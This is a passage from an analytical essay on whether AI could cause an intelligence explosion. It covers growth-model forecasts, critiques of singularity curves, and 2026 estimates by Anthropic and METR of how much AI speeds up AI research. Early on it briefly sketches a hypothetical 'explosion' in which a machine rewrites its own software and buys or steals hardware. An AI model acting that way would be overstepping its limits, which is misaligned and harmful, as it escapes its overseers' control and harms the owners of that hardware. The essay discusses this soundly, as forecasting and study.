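The speed of growth depends on the length of each round as well as the ratio. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons, and the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down after 28 minutes. The count rose this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the reaction had reached the same ratio without those late neutrons, the count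 would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Yudkowsky describes three futures under this model. In a "fizzle", with the ratio well below one, millions of machines as clever as John von Neumann achieve little more than one of them would, because no easy discoveries remain. In a "combustion", with the ratio just above one, AI takes over a growing share of the world's thinking and economic growth gradually speeds up. In an "explosion", a machine rewrites its own software and buys or steals more hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a new chip factory.

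### What could hold the ratio down

Hanson argued in 1998 that people use up the easiest improvements first. Students get better at learning as they learn, but teachers start with the most valuable ideas, so the benefit of further schooling tapers off. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but the rise did not speed up towards the end. Computers helped engineers design chips, but chips kept improving at the same rate because the designs had become harder.

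He also distinguished a higher level of output from faster growth. A machine that calculates ten times as fast makes some products cheaper, which raises output once but doesn't make it grow faster the following year. Hanson pointed out on the mailing list that growth had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over a few decades with little effect on growth. Hal Finney answered that computers might not yet do enough of the world's thinking to matter. Hanson estimated that even if they came to do most of it, the economy might double every two years or so. That is about ten times faster than it grows now, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

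The philosopher Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that superintelligences would need money, experimental results and the cooperation of slower people and companies, so a few of them would hardly speed up the economy. He also saw no reason to expect human-level machines to make themselves smarter, since human scientists have the same level of intelligence and have not done so.

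More's argument is strongest when there are only a few machines, but companies now run many. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were doing research and engineering at any one time on the most-used internal platform of the AI company Anthropic in August 2026. The agents still have to wait for experiments, as More predicted.

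Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, argued more generally in the same 1998 discussion that any singularity disappears from an equation once somebody adds a "resistive term". He said the real world always has one, such as failures of power or attacks by the people left behind. But the singularity disappears only if the resistance grows along with the thing it resists. A skydiver stops accelerating because air resistance rises with speed until it balances the skydiver's weight. Constant drag would only reduce the acceleration. Benford therefore needs evidence that the obstacles get worse as the machines improve.

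Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives reasons why progress may be hard to speed up. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. The number of drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad also argues that a single process that is hard to speed up, such as building chip plants, can hold back the rest. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms.

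Thorstad's last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence rose in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and few people would say that they have. He asked defenders to name a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. One candidate is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It has doubled repeatedly, but so has the computing power used to achieve it.

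Thorstad also disputes the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who in his view was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but could design a computer, when the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, and that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer. Nick Bostrom argued that machine intelligence will grow at a rate equal to the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Thorstad finds several of the improvements Bostrom lists plausible, but sees no evidence that they would continue for long enough.

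### Why harder ideas may not be enough to stop it

The best reply to Thorstad also comes from his own figures for semiconductors, which show that the return on research effort was still high even though ideas became much harder to find. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors about every two years for 43 years, or about 21 times in total. Research productivity fell eighteenfold over that period, so research effort must have risen about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of transistors.

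As ideas have become harder to find, the extra research effort has had to come from more people and more money. If better chips and software supplied more and better AI researchers, progress could speed up even as ideas kept getting harder. To prevent this, the obstacles would have to grow faster than the supply of researchers, and the historical record on chips does not show that.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) work this reply out in detail in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. They too put the historical return on hardware research at about five. In their analysis, progress accelerates if doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. They divide AI development into three feedback loops and expect AI to take them over in the order shown in the table. The odds in each row are for that loop combined with the ones above it.

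| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Typical delay | Odds of acceleration | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data, training methods | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | 13 powers of ten |
| Chip technology | Design of chips and of the process for making them | Many months | About 75% | A further 6 |
| Chip production | Mining, building and running the factories | Years | About 90% | A further 5, or 14 with solar power from space |

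The room for improvement is in effective computing power, which counts better software as if it were more hardware. If software alone cannot sustain an intelligence explosion, slower feedback loops might still produce one, with more warning. For example, in a factory run by robots, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and any improvement in their design adds to that growth.

The researchers based these odds on their own judgement and left out human obstacles such as regulation and war. They cite an estimate that each doubling of research thinking yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range is too wide to show whether the loop would speed up or slow down.

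Whether the return lies above or below one may matter less than it seems, because progress that is slowing down can still be very fast for a while. (This return counts doublings, so it differs from the ratio in the earlier example, although one is the dividing line for both.) Suppose AI systems do all the research, their output rises in proportion to software efficiency, and the first doubling takes a year. At a return of 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and a thousandfold improvement takes a little over six years. At a return of exactly one it takes ten years, and at 0.8 it takes about 25. But if the first doubling took only a month, even a return of 0.8 would bring a thousandfold improvement in about two years.

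### How much AI was speeding up AI research in 2026

Most figures on this subject come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, up from "effectively nothing" at the start of the year (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). Mint gives the February figure as less than 1%. "Leads" is the fourth level on a scale from zero to five by the research group Epoch AI, and means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, but none was fully autonomous.

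Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of contribution, so the company used its own product to grade that product. Even if the reported 26% share is accurate, it is a poor guide to speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

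Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strongly improvements in algorithms speed up further discoveries. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new discoveries by 0.4% directly, because researchers build on better methods, and by another 0.5% because the resulting AI is a better research assistant. The total is 0.9%, less than the initial 1%, so growth slows down unless people keep adding chips or staff. If the second effect rose to 0.7%, the total would be 1.1% and progress would speed up without more chips or staff. Cunningham and colleagues call that a self-sustaining acceleration.

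To apply this to real data, they use Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents came into use. Over ten points, gains of 9% would make research 2.4 times as productive, while gains of 15% would make it four times as productive. They stress that the data are poor and that the gain per point has been rising lately, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

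Such an acceleration could also stop again. If training a model requires two processes of equal cost and AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half, and further progress has to wait for the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. They also cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. Experiments are therefore another possible limit, because additional AI researchers might have to wait for the same chips. The Decoder reports that human review of code is the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

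In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the unpublished version of the same report, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true value could plausibly exceed two.

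METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, lists earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models.

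| Speed-up | Who estimated it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic, system card for Opus 5.5 | Pace of AI progress |
| 1.7 | Anthropic, system card for Haiku 5.5 | Pace of AI progress, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Benchmark index, with those unreleased models |
| 1.4 | METR | Benchmarks, with other companies' models included |
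| 12 | Anthropic staff in informal polls | Their own productivity |

The last figure is the least useful, because METR itself treated the polls as very weak evidence and because a person who writes code twelve times as fast does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In a note on its own survey of AI use, METR (2026) cites a finding that people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

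METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. If progress is now 1.9 or 2 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. By that estimate, AI had not clearly doubled Anthropic's progress even by October. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, nevertheless thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

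METR's result is compatible with the estimate by Cunningham, who also works at METR. Anthropic's computing power kept growing throughout the period, but no faster than before. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue with computing power and staff held fixed, and nobody has tested that.

It is still disputed whether recent AI progress is a jump or faster growth, a distinction Hanson draws. thezvi concedes that one can make a case from released models alone for a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The unreleased models make the trend look steeper, but outsiders cannot examine them. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the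 redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what drives the speed-up could help others go faster.

METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. In January, researchers at Georgetown University's CSET had warned in *When AI Builds AI* that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

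All of these measurements concern AI research, while Vinge's claim about speed covers progress in general. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities could improve rapidly in work where a computer can check the answer within seconds, such as making a program run faster. Fields that depend on slow physical tests, such as medicine, would gain much less.

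## What a curve of progress can show about the future

A drawing on the blog *Wait But Why* did much to popularize Vinge's comparison. In *The AI Revolution* (January 2015), the blogger Tim Urban quotes Vinge's line about the rise of human life on Earth and puts a graph below it, with time running to the right and human progress running upwards. The curve stays almost flat until it reaches a stick figure, then turns almost straight up just beyond it. Urban then redraws the graph without the part beyond the figure, because on a time graph "you can't see what's to your right" (*The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, 2015, a copy of the article).

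Urban's two drawings are inconsistent. If nobody can see to the right of the figure, Urban can't either, yet he filled that part in in the first drawing. The near-vertical line is his forecast that progress is about to become far faster. Anyone who trusted the forecast could read off the height of the line at any later date, so a steep line can still be predictable. A dropped stone, for example, keeps speeding up as it falls, and it is easy to calculate when it will land. Urban also had to assume that "human progress" is a single quantity. It has no unit, and he could have made the same line look gentle by stretching the time axis.

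The curve shows why a person's sense of what is normal can mislead them. Suppose something grows by 10% a year. Each year feels much like the last, but the next ten years will add about 2.6 times as much as the past ten did. Anyone who expects the next decade's gain to match the last decade's will underestimate it by more than half.

Urban also imagines a time traveller from 1750 who might be shocked to death by modern cars, phones and space stations. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the traveller was George Washington. Urban calls the amount of change needed to cause such a shock a "Die Progress Unit". He guesses that one unit took over 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years once farming had begun, and only a couple of hundred years after the industrial revolution.

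Nobody has measured these shocks, and the traveller illustrates the size of a change better than how far ahead people can see. Washington would be amazed because he had missed more than 250 years of news, but people who lived through those years saw most of the changes coming at least a little in advance. Some parts of modern life, such as presidential elections and tax disputes, would also be more familiar to him than Urban suggests.

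### Three curves that start alike

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in each period. If it starts at y₀ and doubles every d years, its value after t years is y₀ × 2^(t/d). A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every ten years reaches 1,024 after a century, and on a graph of that century the curve seems to turn upwards around year 70. After two centuries it reaches about a million. On a graph of both centuries, the whole first century, including the apparent turn, looks like a flat line along the bottom, and the curve seems to turn upwards around year 170.

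An exponential curve has no fixed point where it turns steep. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made this objection to Ray Kurzweil's graphs in an essay for The Technium, writing that the point at which an exponential seems to rise to infinity will always be "just about now". People usually end their graphs at the present, so the steep part appears there. The same curve plotted in 1900 would have seemed to turn steep just before 1900.

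Kelly also criticised Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in the history of life and technology with logarithmic scales on both axes. On a logarithmic time axis, the steps from 1,000 years ago to 100 and from 100 to 10 take up equal space, and the present is infinitely far along. A straight line on the chart therefore always runs towards a singularity at the present day. Kurzweil had stopped his line about thirty years before the present. When the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, the singularity appeared to be happening already.

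Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, answered that he meant something like the event horizon around a black hole, which is difficult but not impossible to see past, and that he had never meant a point of infinity. The metaphor survives this answer, but the graph no longer supports it, because nothing in the shape of an exponential curve marks a point where foresight ends.

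Unlike an exponential curve, a hyperbolic curve has a singularity, a date at which its value becomes infinite. In its simplest form, the value at time t equals C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is the date of the singularity, when the formula divides by zero. The value doubles each time the remaining time halves. If 20 years remain, the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5, the third 2.5 and the fourth 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 20 years.

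Logistic growth looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling K. Its formula is K/(1 + (K/y₀ − 1)e^(−rt)), where r is the early growth rate. Yeast in a jar of sugar water grows roughly like this. The table compares the three curves when all start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic, infinite at year 20 | Logistic, ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
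| 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.43 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.83 | 4 | 2.73 |
| 19 | 3.73 | 20 | 3.42 |
| 50 | 32 | −0.67 | 8.65 |

At year 5 the three values lie within about 7% of one another, so ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. By year 50 one quantity has grown 32-fold and another has nearly stopped growing. The hyperbolic formula gives a negative number, which is impossible for the size of a population or an economy.

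In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis argues that runaway growth is impossible because every natural process that seems exponential turns out to follow an S-shaped curve. He expects growth after the point that Kurzweil calls the "knee" to be only about ten times the growth before it.

Modis is surely right that a ceiling exists, because no physical quantity grows forever. His tenfold limit is much less secure, because it assumes that the knee is where the S-curve starts to fall away from the exponential. Kelly's objection that an exponential has no knee applies here too. New methods can also start new curves. Computers kept improving after vacuum tubes reached their limit because transistors replaced them.

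### A formula that reached infinity on a Friday

The best-known attempt to fit a hyperbola to human history is "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", which Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published in the journal *Science* in November 1960. They proposed that a larger human population might cope with nature better and grow faster, because people can talk to one another and cooperate. By contrast, animal populations are usually assumed to grow more slowly as they get crowded, because their members compete for food.

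They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a formula:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

Here N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the date in the title. The formula's results differed from population estimates by only about 7% on average. The date also seemed robust. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years from the population figures available to him, and Napoleon to within 30. The paper's own margin was five and a half years.

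One year before doomsday, τ is 1, so the formula gives a population of 179 billion. The real population in November 2025 was about 8.3 billion, so the formula's figure is about 22 times too high. The next table compares the formula's values for earlier years with United Nations estimates and gives the growth rate the formula requires.

| Middle of year | Formula, billions | Real population, billions | Growth required by the formula |
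|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 16% |

On the day before doomsday, the formula gives about 62 trillion people, with a little over two square metres of land each. It had to fail well before then, because with a year to go the population would have to double in six months, which is shorter than a human pregnancy. It also fails when extended backwards, where it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

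Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite and was using the equation to draw attention to how fast it was growing. His paper ends with a call for a way to bring the average family down to a little over two children. The world average has since fallen to roughly that number, without compulsion in most countries.

The curve stopped fitting because advances in knowledge stopped leading to more births. For most of history, better farming meant more food, more food meant more surviving children, and some of those children improved farming further. During the twentieth century, parents in one country after another became richer and had fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), and has since halved.

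The forecast still looked accurate for decades. A bibliography by Umpleby lists a 1975 check called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own from 1987, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found the population still ahead in 1994, halfway between the forecast's publication and the date it predicted. By then the growth rate had been falling for a quarter of a century. A change in the growth rate takes a long time to show in the total, so a forecaster who checks only the total may keep trusting a formula long after the mechanism behind it has stopped working.

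*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the doomsday model's error to its lack of a limit on resources. Its sequel, *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model*, adds a limit and obtains a curve that levels off and fits reasonably well. But resource limits are probably not the reason population growth slowed, since food per person was rising at the time. The first article also mentions that a doomsday around 2100 fits the data reasonably well if the exponent is adjusted to match, so two thousand years of population figures could not settle the date to within seventy years.

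A singularity in a formula therefore marks the place where the formula fails. Something the formula leaves out has to take over before that date, but we can't tell from the mathematics what it will be. In 1960 it might have been famine, war or birth control. It turned out to be smaller families, and the world's population was growing by less than 1% a year as the predicted doomsday approached. This case fits Vinge's 2005 definition of a singularity as a place where some regularity is lost, and it shows that the loss need not be dramatic.

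*1960* (Alexander, 2019) suggests that the singularity was cancelled rather than refuted. In its account, growth once fed on itself partly because more people meant more researchers, and slower population growth broke this loop. If companies could buy AI systems to do the work of researchers, the loop might restart without more births. Whether it would sustain itself depends on the returns to research effort.

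### Growth in steps

A history in which growth has sped up can be described as a smooth hyperbola or as Hanson's growth modes, a series of steady exponentials, each much faster than the last. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits both to 54 estimates of world output, the value of everything people produce, going back two million years. Hanson adapted most of the estimates from a series by the economic historian Brad De Long. In the May 2000 version, the best hyperbola has an average error of 10% and reaches infinity in 2004, while a combination of three exponentials has an average error of 1.7%.

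The table shows Hanson's preferred fit. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison, although it is not economic output.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
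| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

One possible explanation is that a faster way of growing becomes possible only once an economy has reached a certain size or density. The new mode then starts as a small sector, and total growth hardly changes until that sector is large. A simple sum of exponentials treats the old and new sectors as separate. Hanson used a more flexible form, (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a), in which *x* and *y* are the outputs of the two modes and *a* sets how abruptly one gives way to the other. When *a* is 1, this is the ordinary sum. A large value makes the switch sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. He estimated that *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for the same land, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which helped farming.

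Hanson guessed at a fourth economic mode by assuming that the next speed-up would resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the industrial economy's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three earlier speed-up ratios gives new doubling times between about 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision comes from having only three ratios, one of which concerns brains. When Hanson used the ordinary sum, the same method gave doubling times from under three weeks to four years. He had given a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a message posted in June 1998, and his December 2000 abstract describes the next mode's doubling time as "measured in days, not years". The estimates all imply much faster growth than today's but have very little else in common.

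Hanson's figure for industry, a doubling time of 6.3 years, also looks doubtful now. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, which he explained by saying that the change to the faster mode was still under way. World output then took about 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. If the true doubling time of the industrial mode is 15 or 20 years, the same ratios give a next doubling time of roughly three to seven weeks. That is slower than his forecast but still extremely fast, because the result depends mainly on assuming that the next mode will again be more than a hundred times faster.

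His dates for the next transition are even weaker. Depending on what he held constant between modes, it should have come in 1976 or 1996, or would come around 2070 or in 2120. He tested both models by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and forecasting the next hundred years. Output grew 37-fold, while the ordinary sum model forecast 35-fold growth and the model he preferred forecast only 22-fold.

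Hanson also gave an example of how a transition might look to people living through it. The new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its earlier value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. Economists would struggle to notice either increase. Within the following six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. If growth comes in steps like this, a graph of total output would give almost no warning, and people would have to look for a small sector that was already growing at the new speed.

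### Growth as one long acceleration

In 2020 David Roodman, then an economist at Open Philanthropy, added chance to the hyperbola to find out whether the agricultural and industrial revolutions were real breaks or only fluctuations along a single accelerating path. His main data run from 10,000 BCE, when he puts world output at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when it was about $74 trillion.

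The core of the model is one equation, in which y is world output:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. If the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, the next ones would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and the formula would reach infinity around 2060.

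Roodman's full model puts the median date earlier, in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He let random shocks push growth up or down at every moment, so that a plague or a lost invention could delay everything after it. He then simulated 10,000 alternative histories, in which the economy sometimes exploded thousands of years ago and sometimes still had not by the year 5000. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these paths. The estimated chance that output never explodes was about 1 in 10⁶⁹, although he had hoped that the random shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

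A chance that small is a reason to distrust the model, since physics rules out infinite output. Roodman himself found other reasons. When he fitted the model only to data before 1820, real output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths. The next two data points, 1870 and 1913, were also unusually high, and four points since 1990 were unusually low. If the model were right, such surprises would be scattered at random. Their clustering suggests that the nineteenth century broke from the earlier pattern and that growth since 1990 has been steadier than hyperbolic growth would be.

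People can already check Roodman's simple fitted curve against actual growth. It puts the world economy at $500 trillion in 2037, nearly seven times the 2019 figure, which would take average growth of about 11% a year. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year since 2019.

Roodman draws a more modest conclusion from the model than the date it gives. He thinks the long-run economy may be much less stable than two centuries of fairly smooth growth suggest. Economists often expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less this century, but he points out that their standard models produce steady growth only because the modelers built it in. When the economy can use its output to increase every input, including technology, growth almost always speeds up or slows down. When he also lets natural resources run down, output no longer becomes infinite, and explosive growth can turn into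 collapse.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* treats the same sensitivity as a reason for doubt. In a model where machines do all the work, output depends on the stock of machines raised to some power. Growth slows because of diminishing returns if the power is slightly below 1, but if it is slightly above 1, growth accelerates and output reaches infinity in a finite time. If an economy starts out growing at 3% a year, then after the stock of machines doubles, it grows at about 3.1% with a power of 1.05 and about 2.9% with a power of 0.95. No statistician could reliably tell these rates apart in real data, yet output reaches infinity after about 670 years in the first case and never does in the second.

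### How good are the old numbers?

Hanson's and Roodman's fits both depend on figures for times when nobody kept accounts. Roodman's output for 10,000 BCE is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a standard figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived near that level until about 1800, so output before then mostly tracks population. Two studies of output and one of population therefore give much less independent evidence of acceleration than three studies of separate data would.

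The population figures are partly guesses. Many come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whom Roodman quotes as saying, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." A modest error can greatly change the estimated growth rate. If 4 million people in 10,000 BCE became 5 million by 5,000 BCE, the population grew by about 0.0045% a year. If the later figure should have been 10 million, growth was four times as fast, and much of the later acceleration had already happened.

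In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, made the most detailed criticism. He argued that the early data are too poor to show that growth rose smoothly with the size of the economy before the industrial revolution. He thought Hanson's separate exponentials were the neatest alternative, but also that growth within each era might have been irregular, below some rough maximum. He had gathered radiocarbon studies of ancient settlement, which suggested that farming sped up growth at different times in different regions.

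Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to output (a B of 1), while any B above zero leads to infinity. He accepted that accelerations may come in episodes and that, with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than an argument in words. But he did not think episodes would make the future less extreme. If Hanson's next mode doubled output every two weeks and lasted nine doublings, it would end in about four months. Another speed-up of the same size would cut the doubling time to a few hours, and the one after that to about a minute.

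Garfinkel's criticism weakens the dates much more than the general pattern. Even rough figures show that the economy grows far faster now than it did in the Stone Age, and Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats this as undisputed. It offers two possible explanations, continuous acceleration and the appearance of a new growth mode. Under either, a rise above today's growth rate would have precedents. That gives Vinge's claim about speed some support, though none of these models contains a term for intelligence.

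### Choosing what to plot

In Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge, the computer scientist Alexander Chislenko recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. A child one metre tall at five would pass an average giraffe before he was twenty. Chislenko thought that serious forecasters did something similar. They first plotted population, then switched to energy use when population growth slowed. When growth in energy use slowed too, they turned to the expansion into space, and then to computer memory and speed. He wrote that people always pay most attention to the quantities "that are just about to peak".

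The remark has some mathematical support. A logistic curve gains the most per year when it is halfway to its ceiling, so excitement about yearly gains would be greatest when only one more doubling was left. As a forecasting rule, though, it can miss by decades. Computers were Chislenko's most recent example in 1998, and they are enormously more powerful today.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, builds part of a talk around his "uncomfortable relationship with a single graph of AI progress". He thinks AI systems will probably improve much faster than people expect (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*). How much a single graph can support that prediction depends on what its vertical axis measures.

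The best systems' scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index have risen roughly in a straight line in recent years. Over the same years, METR's time horizon, which measures task length, appears to have doubled at a steady rate. These trends are consistent with each other. Similarly, a straight line of earthquake magnitudes represents exponential growth in energy, because each additional point of magnitude means about 32 times as much energy.

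Suppose that a system gains ten points a year on an index and that every five points double the length of task it can finish. If it starts with one-hour tasks, it could finish four-hour tasks after one year, 16-hour tasks after two and 64-hour tasks after three. A graph of the index would be a straight line, while a graph of the hours would get steeper each year. The system's score on any single test cannot exceed 100%, so it would climb and then flatten like a logistic curve, even if the system kept improving at the same pace.

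None of these graphs shows what the progress is worth. If employers mostly need help with tasks of an hour or less, an increase in task length from 16 hours to 64 changes little for them. If the valuable work comes in projects that take months, the same systems might have little effect for several years and then a very large one. To infer Vinge's claim about scale from either curve, a forecaster would need to know how task length translates into effects on the world.

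An AI system's time horizon could become infinite even if its abilities were still finite. A person who can plan and correct mistakes well enough can keep working on a project for as long as it takes. An AI system with the same ability might succeed at the stated rate on tasks of any length, and its time horizon would then have no upper limit. A curve fitted to earlier systems might give a definite date for this, just as von Foerster's title names a particular Friday. Once a system reached that point, METR would need a different test to measure further progress.

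## Predicting the actions of a more intelligent agent

Vinge first ran into the limits of foresight as a writer, when he tried something close to a sequel to his chimpanzee story, "Bookworm, Run!" The new story was to be about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on predicting smarter agents, opens with Vinge's account of this. An author can't write a character's brilliant way out of a trap without thinking of it first.

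A forecaster seems to be in the same position as the author. The argument for strong unpredictability has four steps:

1. Once superintelligence exists, its choices decide what happens.
2. To know what a smarter agent will choose, a forecaster must be at least as smart as that agent.
3. No human forecaster is as smart as a superintelligence.
4. So no human forecaster can foresee what happens.

Yudkowsky illustrates step 2 with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A spectator who could predict every move Deep Blue would make could play those moves against Kasparov herself and do exactly as well as the computer. Ordinary spectators can't play that well, so they can't predict Deep Blue's moves. Its programmers couldn't predict them either, because Deep Blue played better than they did.

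### Where the argument fails

Step 2 holds only for exact predictions at every turn. If a chess player in check has only one legal move, any beginner can predict it. In noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so a superintelligence could not improve on it.

A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* raised a different objection, that someone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper without being good at chess. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so working through a single three-minute move by hand would take more than a thousand years, even at one position a second. The objection shows that prediction takes computation rather than insight, but nobody could finish the computation by hand before Deep Blue moved.

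Step 1 is also too strong. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. A superintelligence could not predict the thirteenth bounce either, though it might rebuild the table to send the ball where it wanted. Its choices decide only the events it can control, and the rest stay about as hard to forecast as they are now.

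The most serious mistake is the move from what the agent will do (step 2) to what will happen as a result (step 4). People can often predict a result without knowing the actions that lead to it.

### Predicting the result without the moves

The chess rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo turns players' past results into numbers. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is:

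E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

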